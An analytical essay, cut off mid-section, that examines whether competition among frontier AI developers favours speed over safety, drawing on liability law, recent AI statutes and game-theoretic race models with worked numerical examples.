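# Do Ungoverned Markets Favour Speed over Safety in AI Development?

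## The claim and what would test it

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models that are among the most capable available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for the same customers, engineers and computer chips, and each wants to release a stronger model before the others do. They also do a lot of work on safety. They test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse, protect their models from theft, fund research into how models go wrong, and occasionally delay or cancel a release.

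An ungoverned market is one with no enforced safety rules specific to AI, though general law, such as liability for negligence, still applies. Many people expect developers in such a market to release models too fast and spend too little on safety. Others expect customers, courts, reputation and the fear of disaster to keep developers careful.

The pessimistic claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, competition always pushes developers to train or release the next model sooner, at the expense of safety. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that some critics hold roughly this view, arguing that the money behind faster development "will always loom larger" than any push for oversight. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing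 to go public at valuations that only better and better models can justify.

Figures like these establish heavy pressure, but they do not show that markets always favour speed over safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race one another to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think the most likely explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make established industries pay for more of the harm they do.

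That explanation leads to the weak form of the claim, that competition pushes developers towards speed unless certain conditions hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this position, granting that rivalry can lead to less evaluation and earlier release but adding that this "does not imply that competition invariably reduces safety". The weak form is easier to believe, but it risks being empty, because its defenders could explain away any counterexample by adding a new condition. It is useful only if they state the conditions in advance.

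Both forms of the claim are about what markets do systematically. A chief executive can rush or delay a release in any market, depending on how careful they are. A systematic tendency comes from the incentives, so it should appear in different companies, persist when management changes, and grow stronger as rivals catch up.

"Too fast" also needs a standard of comparison. It could mean faster than developers would choose if they could make binding agreements with one another, or faster than would be best for everyone, including people who never bought the product. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the first standard, the developers' joint interest, and acknowledges that it leaves out losses to consumers and outsiders. A market that isn't too fast by this standard could therefore still be too fast for the public.

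### Why competition might favour speed

External harm is damage that falls on people other than a producer and its customers, and the price of the product does not reflect it. Askell and colleagues use the example of a car with faulty brakes to explain why companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm. An injured driver can at least complain to the manufacturer or buy another make next time, but an injured pedestrian had no part in the sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example from AI, in which someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent and the harm falls on the victim. A developer with no competitors would still have too little reason to prevent external harm, so evidence of such harm alone cannot show that competition is to blame.

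Rivalry can lead AI developers to test less, because releasing first may bring a larger share of the market, customers who find it troublesome to switch, and early access to scarce chips and researchers. Suppose three developers each plan three months of testing, and one cuts this to one month. That developer is now more likely to release first, which gives the others a reason to cut their testing too. Once all three have done so, they will probably release in much the same order as they would have anyway, but every model on sale will be riskier.

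This is a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not holding back, even though all would gain if all held back. According to OpenAI's *Cooperation on safety*, companies may all prefer to release safe systems, but many believe doing so is too risky because a competitor might beat them to market.

Some collective action problems among companies benefit the public. In a price war, each company would rather that all kept prices high, but customers pay less because none does. A race that sacrifices safety, however, harms the public as well as the companies.

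How much a company gains by being first is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues concede that companies arriving late often do better than pioneers, since they can build on the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. They say they are analysing pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If that advantage is small, developers have much less reason to rush. But the pressure can exist without a final prize, because developers who must stay ahead from one model to the next have a reason to hurry each time, especially when the gap between them is narrow.

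Buyers may also be unable to judge a product's safety. A diner can read a restaurant's menu and prices but cannot see the kitchen, so a restaurant that cleans less can charge less without losing customers, at least until somebody falls ill. Similarly, buyers of AI quickly notice whether a model writes good code or answers promptly, but they can hardly judge how likely it is to help a stranger build a weapon or to misbehave in an untested situation. Askell and colleagues compare this with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect, and add that developers may not know how safe their own models are either. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and nobody can test every possible input. A developer who sincerely overestimates a model's safety may therefore release a dangerous one, which would not by itself support the claim about competition.

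### What pulls the other way

Some buyers pay for reliability. A bank or hospital that relies on a model for its daily work will suffer if the model fails, and it can switch to another supplier. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, criticise existing models of AI races for leaving out users' trust, which may affect how quickly people adopt a system and therefore how much a developer gains by rushing. They leave open whether trust slows a risky race or speeds it up. Pressure from customers works best against failures that they notice and suffer themselves. It does little to protect people who aren't customers, such as a pedestrian.

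Through liability, courts can make a company pay even people who never dealt with it. Concern for reputation can also encourage safety. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, was that developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" for fear of a backlash from the public and regulators. The phrase refers to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. But lawsuits require a plaintiff who can trace the injury to the developer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

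Finally, a large enough disaster would ruin the developer as well. Han and colleagues think many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users. If so, developers have a self-interested reason to be careful where the stakes are highest.

There are two difficulties with this, and I think the objection from limited funds is the easier to state exactly.

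A company cannot lose more than it has. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) puts the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion and notes that an AI system might help someone spread a worse virus. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing damage on that scale. Removing the risk is worth $160 billion to the public, on average, but only $10 billion to the developer, since the remaining loss falls on the victims.

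The other difficulty is that one developer's caution does not protect it from a rival's disaster, so fear of catastrophe can give it a reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a company releases a system it considers worse than no system at all, because it expects a rival's to be even worse.

### When safety work sells and when it only delays

Speed and safety compete for the same resources. Chips that are running safety experiments cannot train a stronger model or serve customers at the same time. But much safety work also improves the product. A model that follows instructions, invents fewer facts and resists attempts to hijack it is both safer and easier to sell. A developer that cared only about profit would still pay for much of this work.

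Other safety work brings in no revenue. A developer might hold a finished model for two months while outside experts check whether it could help a terrorist, and most customers would notice only that the model came late. Some precautions also make the product worse or rule out a line of business. Askell and colleagues give the examples of limiting the speed of self-driving cars and refusing to build certain facial recognition systems.

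A developer's total safety budget is therefore poor evidence for or against the strong claim. Heavy spending on reliability is compatible with the claim because reliability is profitable. The claim can be tested only by looking at whether developers take precautions that cost more than they earn.

### The law that already applies

No frontier developer now works in a fully ungoverned market. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, under general liability law, American developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably endanger. When they wrote, courts had decided few if any cases about general-purpose models, so the strength of that duty was uncertain.

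California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The law, held in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which model abilities call for which safeguards. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the penalty for a violation is at most $1 million.

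New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The bill published by the New York State Senate shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that an Illinois law starting at the same time adds independent audits.

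The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

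These laws differ greatly in force. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The law does not set a minimum standard of safety or a limit on speed. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

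Even so, the laws make recent conduct harder to interpret. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document matching its safety practices to the California and European requirements, and stated that some of its internal practices go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). An outsider who sees OpenAI run a test often cannot tell whether it would have done so without the law. Companies' voluntary practices have also influenced the law. When California's legislature made safety frameworks compulsory, it noted that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily.

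The years before the statutes offer better evidence of how ungoverned markets behave, though even then a company may have behaved well to keep regulators away. Voluntary standards can also acquire legal weight, because courts often treat a failure to follow industry practice as evidence of negligence. The most informative cases are those from before August 2025, and later ones in which a developer clearly did more than the law required or weakened a safeguard that the law left to its discretion.

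### What would count as evidence

The most direct support for the claim would be a developer weakening a safeguard because a rival had done so or was about to release a stronger model. That motive is hard to establish because developers also drop safeguards that turn out not to work. A reason recorded at the time of the decision is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, and a pattern across several companies is better than either. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports a possible example, Anthropic's decision to narrow the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, but the timing alone does not show why Anthropic did it.

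Statements by insiders also deserve some weight. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies say that no company can slow down alone. The petition is good evidence of what they believe, which matters because a developer that expects its rivals to cut corners has a reason to cut them first. It is weaker evidence that slowing down alone would be ruinous, and it is also convenient for a company to say that it would stop if the others did.

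The best evidence against the claim would be a developer that gave up revenue, customers or a lead over rivals for the sake of safety when no law required it. A developer gives up little by delaying a model that was not ready to sell, or by pausing when it is far ahead of everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not itself need to slow down. How strongly this counts against the claim depends on how long the pause lasted and what OpenAI gave up.

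Restraint counts against the claim even if the developer acted only out of fear of lawsuits or of losing customers, because those pressures exist in an ungoverned market. It does not count if a regulator required it.

A single clear case of costly, voluntary restraint would refute the strong form of the claim but count little against the weak form, which allows for exceptions. Testing the weak form requires checking whether restraint appears where the reward for being first is small, where buyers can judge what they are getting and where developers bear the consequences of the harm they cause, and whether it breaks down when those conditions fail.

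## Three models of why rival developers cut safety

Suppose two equally matched firms are racing to release a product that is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each can either test the product first or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one skips, it wins 80 percent of the time because it avoids the delay. But each firm that skips adds an independent 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for both. The table shows how much a firm wins on average.

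| | Its rival tests | Its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| The firm tests | 50 | 18 |
| The firm skips | 72 | 40.5 |

If only one firm skips safety work, the prize of 100 has a 90 percent chance of surviving. The firm that skips gets 80 percent of the prize, for an expected value of 72, and its rival gets 20 percent, for an expected value of 18. If both skip, the prize has only an 81 percent chance of surviving (0.9 × 0.9), and each firm's half has an expected value of 40.5.

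Skipping the tests gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does. It gets 72 rather than 50 if the rival tests, and 40.5 rather than 18 if the rival skips. So both firms skip, even though neither has misjudged the danger, and each gets 40.5 instead of the 50 it would get if both tested. A firm that tested alone would give up most of its chance of winning and still face the 10 percent risk that its rival creates. A promise to test wouldn't help much, because each firm could raise its payoff from 50 to 72 by breaking it.

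This is a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of a collective action problem. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, among other works, denies that AI developers face one. The numbers above are invented, and different ones could change the result. The game counts only the firms' own losses, so any harm to the public is additional.

### Racing to the Precipice

Researchers who study AI races keep returning to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

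A team with a capability of 0.9 that chooses a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.1. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 that chooses a safety level of 0.3 and scores 0.2. The less able team builds the first AI, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, teams usually differ by several points, and a team gains only one point by abandoning safety altogether, which rarely changes the winner. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able and the most reckless one wins, so they all end up taking no precautions.

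How much a team minds losing also matters. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. With e at 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and with e at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. One could read enmity as the share of the prize that a company loses by coming second.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But one time in n the team would have won anyway, and then it has only made disaster slightly more likely, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n). If that value is more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

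Under the formula, more teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to be what causes the disaster. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams choose full safety, while five teams create a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five lowers the chance to 20 percent.

Their most surprising result is that information can raise the risk of disaster. For the same two teams, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows anything about capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When both teams' capabilities are known, a leader with a rival close behind must also cut safety to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so it can be careful only if its lead is large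 enough.

Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object that in this model the slightest lead guarantees victory. They add chance, so a small lead makes a team only somewhat more likely to win. Teams that learn they are far apart then compete less, but teams that learn they are close cut more corners. Unless small leads are very decisive, the first effect is usually stronger, and openness then makes the race safer. I find this version more realistic for AI, where a training run can disappoint and a late idea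 can overturn a lead.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, because the teams that fall behind tend to skimp most on safety, and each team can leave some of the work of preventing a disaster to the others.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe. Spending more on safety therefore delays AGI.

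If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

There is also a critical market size above which the firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet they race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

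A made-up example shows that this can be rational. Suppose four equal firms race to build AGI for a prize of 100, and AGI carries a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100 and none gets the prize. Winning is worth −20 (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100), so no firm would build AGI if the others stayed out. But if the others carry on, a firm that drops out still faces the catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −60. Staying in gives it a one-in-four chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe, which adds 10 and raises its payoff to −50. All four therefore race, although each would be 50 better off if they all stopped.

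The example assumes that one firm's departure leaves the danger unchanged. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of when rivals deploy AGI. The risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about timing, so even a much larger catastrophe would not deter anyone. That conclusion seems too strong for a real developer that believes its own choices affect the risk, because such a developer has some reason to be careful even when its rivals are not.

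Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of doom in markets below the critical size and raises it in markets above that size. According to Dziuda, firms with few competitors can use the extra resources to pursue both safety and new capability. The effect on risk probably reverses because firms that expect a valuable prize spend part of any extra money on protecting it. In a crowded market, firms value the prize only because the alternative is losing to someone else, so they spend the extra money on winning. If so, restricting access to chips could increase the risk where there are few developers.

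Polborn (2025) had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of firms a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In Polborn's model, each firm decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the least restricted version determines the risk for everyone. Adding a second firm makes matters worse, but adding more firms after that improves them, provided that no firm values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

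In Polborn's numerical example, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If the contest is so decisive that a firm 10 percent stronger than its only rival has odds of about 17 to 1 of winning, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent with two firms and 32 percent with five. If the same advantage gives odds of only 4 to 3, the chances are about 7 and 4.5 percent. These are the best outcomes the firms can sustain. It is also always possible that every firm will be completely reckless, because a firm cannot lower the risk by being more careful than the most reckless one.

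An additional rival affects incentives differently in the two models. In Polborn's, a firm that loosens its restrictions more than everyone else bears the full danger to itself however many rivals it has, but a small advantage is less likely to win in a crowded field. So the number of developers alone does not show that a race is getting more dangerous.

### Separating the contest from the shared danger

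Gan separates two reasons why rivals develop AI faster than is best for them as a group. Gan's model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, and each developer chooses how much goes into making models stronger.

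The hazard is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from using capable models, a risk that builds up month by month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Safety research lowers both. A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but spends longer at that level. In Gan's main scenario, slowing down helps because the added knowledge reduces the risk by more than the extra time increases it. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down.

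One reason to hurry is that a lead raises a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with one third if all three are level. The other reason is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A disaster at any developer would ruin all three, but each weighs only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

A rule that sets the same research share for every developer removes both reasons. No developer gains on the others, and the rule accounts for all three developers' losses.

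Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard to be worth accepting, both for developers who are racing and for developers under a common rule. A racing developer needs a reduction of N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With Gan's numbers this is 8.3 percent, of which impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule only the 0.25 for impatience remains, so the developers accept far more delay.

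| | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The chance of catastrophe under a common rule falls further, to 4.1 percent, if every developer also uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety.

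Research would continue even at a share of 0.06 percent, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of the developer's computing power is more than its total at the start. The last row of the table is probably closer to anything governments would impose, and it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

The contest's share of the difference depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

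The answers differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize. Removing either force slows the developers enormously.

The contest also matters less when the danger is smaller. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the improvement when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality is the larger cause.

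### What slows the race in Gan's model

Open source slows the developers to the same pace as a common rule, at least in an ideal form where each immediately publishes every finding about capabilities. Nobody can get ahead, so the contest ends. Because they all work from the same frontier, each developer's research speeds up everyone and adds to the danger they share. Each therefore weighs that danger against the benefit of speed exactly as the group would. Real releases are late and incomplete, so some competition remains. They also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out of the model.

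Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to doing so. But in Gan's model, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up if the prize is small compared with the value each developer keeps regardless of who wins.

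Spending more on safety also helps less than one might expect, because it makes speed less dangerous and developers use some of the benefit to go faster. When all three developers raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they also increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

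Adding developers makes the race worse. Two developers would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, with an 81 percent chance. These results assume that each developer contributes less to the total danger as others join. If each one's contribution stays the same, developers do not necessarily race harder as their number grows, although Gan still finds that the total risk rises as the number increases to five.

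### Where Gan's numbers come from

Nobody has measured the quantities behind these figures. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that split.

The large role of the contest is therefore partly a result of the model's assumptions. Impatience and the hazard externality cannot explain such fast racing at such high risk, so the contest has to explain the rest. But a developer might also race because it underestimates the danger, or because it trusts itself more than its rivals. In the model, either reason would look the same as a strong desire for the prize.

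In some scenarios, no strength of contest makes it best for developers to put exactly half of their computing power into research, as assumed. One such scenario is a takeoff of less than about 13 months, when each month is so dangerous that rushing through has an advantage of its own. Developers still race in short takeoffs. If Gan keeps the original strength of the contest and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, they put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research.

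The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Impatience and the hazard externality alone then push developers past the assumed 50 percent, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. This limit matters because surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan answers that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the risk is close to 75 percent.

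Further failures occur when pausing reduces risk too little, or when almost all the danger comes from using AI models rather than training new ones. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the model has no stable outcome in which all developers behave alike.

Gan also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the takeoff. A real developer that moved chips from research to serving customers would make money from doing so, so slowing down might cost it less than the model implies.

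### If being first is worth little

All these models assume that being first brings a large reward. Suppose instead that the winner of the two-firm game gets 55 and the loser 45. A firm that skips tests while its rival runs them can now expect 47.7, less than the 50 it would get by testing. If its rival skips tests, the firm can expect 42.3 by testing and 40.5 by skipping. Both firms therefore test, even though the danger and the speed advantage are unchanged.

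The same change has a large effect in Gan's model. If a head start matters half as much, developers cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If there were no prize for speed, the chance would fall to 12 percent. That is still twice the figure under a common rule, because each developer ignores the danger to the others.

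The prize may not be large. Legal scholars and economists who worry about concentration think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that tends towards a single supplier, but *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) disputes this. Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly in the racers' own interest. Askell and colleagues' point that latecomers often overtake pioneers also counts against a large prize.

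However, developers' beliefs drive the race. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as UChicago Harris describes it, assumes that firms believe reaching AGI first is enormously valuable. Even if they are wrong, they will race until they find out. The trillions going into AI do not show whether firms hold this belief, since investors might spend as much if they expected several developers to do well.

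### If safety costs little speed

The models also assume that safer developers are slower. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which meeting higher technical safety standards is costly and so slows development. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, speed and safety draw on the same resources. In Polborn's model, more safety means less strength, which lowers a firm's chance of winning much as slower development would.

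If testing did not slow a firm down, skipping it would add a 10 percent risk without raising the firm's chance of winning. Its expected payoff against a rival that tests would fall from 50 to 45. Testing could still be the better choice if it slowed the firm slightly. For example, if skipping it raised the firm's chance of winning from 50 to only 54 percent, the expected payoff would be 48.6, still below 50. Armstrong and colleagues find the same when skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

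The models therefore apply only to safety work that delays a release without making the product easier to sell. A developer is more tempted to skip such work when the delay would use up more of its lead. A two-month delay matters little to a developer that is a year ahead, but a developer with a six-week lead could lose first place.

Making safety research more productive doesn't necessarily end the race either. In Gan's model, a 25 percent increase in its productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same speed. But racing developers respond by putting more into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

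The models also assume that each developer chooses a level of safety or speed and cannot change it after seeing what the others do, whereas real developers can watch one another and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out this limitation in the work of both Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

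## When rivals hold back, and when they do not

In the two-firm game, both firms skipped their tests when doing so added a 10 percent risk of disaster. A larger risk can change their choice. Here p is the risk that each skipping firm adds, and everything else stays the same, including the prize of 100 and the 80 percent chance of winning for a firm that skips alone.

If its rival tests, a firm gets 50 by testing and 80(1 − p) by skipping. The firm then does better by skipping only if p is below 37.5 percent.

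If its rival skips testing, a firm gets 20(1 − p) by testing and 50(1 − p)² by skipping. The (1 − p) is squared when both skip because the prize is exposed to two separate risks. Skipping is better only if 50(1 − p) is more than 20, which means p is below 60 percent.

An outcome is stable if neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. When the risk is below 37.5 percent, only skipping is stable. Between 37.5 and 60 percent, the firms may settle on either testing or skipping, and above 60 percent only testing is stable. The table shows what a firm gets at one level of risk from each range.

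| Risk added by each firm that skips | Both test | It skips alone | It tests alone | Both skip | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 72 | 18 | 40.5 | Both skip |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 12.5 | Both test or both skip |
| 70% | 50 | 24 | 6 | 4.5 | Both test |

In the middle range, each firm wants to do whatever its rival does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A firm's choice then depends heavily on how much it trusts its rival to test. At a risk of 40 percent, it should test only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 percent likely to do so. At a risk of 50 percent, that threshold falls to 20 percent. Promises to test are also useful, because a firm that believes its rival's promise has no reason to break its own.

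But the firms may disagree about the danger. Suppose one thinks p is 10 percent and the other thinks it is 50 percent. The less worried firm skips whatever the other does. The more worried firm expects this and prefers 12.5 to 10, so it skips too.

These thresholds are high because a firm gains a large advantage when it is the only one to skip testing. If that firm won only 60 percent of the time, testing together would be stable once the risk reached 16.7 percent, and skipping together would stop being stable at 20 percent.

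### Two firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, instead of choosing once. They wrote the paper in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. It examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). Its capability is the sum of all its development so far. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, and neither firm can influence it. If g is 0.5, safety keeps up with firms that develop at half speed.

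There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk may grow the further above it goes. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β when both develop at full speed.

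Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always develops at full speed. Pacing firms that are level with each other develop quickly until they reach the threshold, then move with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they wait. If one firm is ahead, its rival races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and let that happen.

### The condition for pacing to pay

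Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. At a discount rate of r, a profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at g(α − β) is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If the rivals race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. With a constant hazard λ, the same starting profit is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), because the chance of losing everything reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would.

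Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ.

The discount rate cancels out, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. In an invented example, α is 0.3 a year, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. Profits then grow by about 10 percent a year if the firms race and 5 percent if they pace. Pacing is better if the hazard is above 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster each year. With a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times that profit if the hazard is 0.02, 10 times if it is 0.05 and 6.7 times if it is 0.10.

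When the hazard rises as the firms move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

This shows only which joint outcome the firms prefer. It does not establish a stable equilibrium, because one firm might gain by racing while the other paces, or have no reason to start pacing while the other races. Fudenberg and Koh settle this with a further proof, which gives two cutoffs.

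| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition above. One direction is easy to see. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm gains by leaving the pacing arrangement to race. It then faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much, since a slower rival takes less of its profit than a racing one would.

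The other direction is harder, because restraint must survive every way a firm might try to get ahead. A simple threat works if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. Both firms pace until one breaks away, after which both race forever.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the amount a leader loses by slowing down alone. When both firms slow down, each loses only (1 − g)(α − β), because it also suffers less from its rival's progress. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

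Between the cutoffs, firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to leave. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races would get 0.3448 per unit of current profit by racing on and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival caught up. This small difference is enough to keep the race going.

### Races that suit both firms

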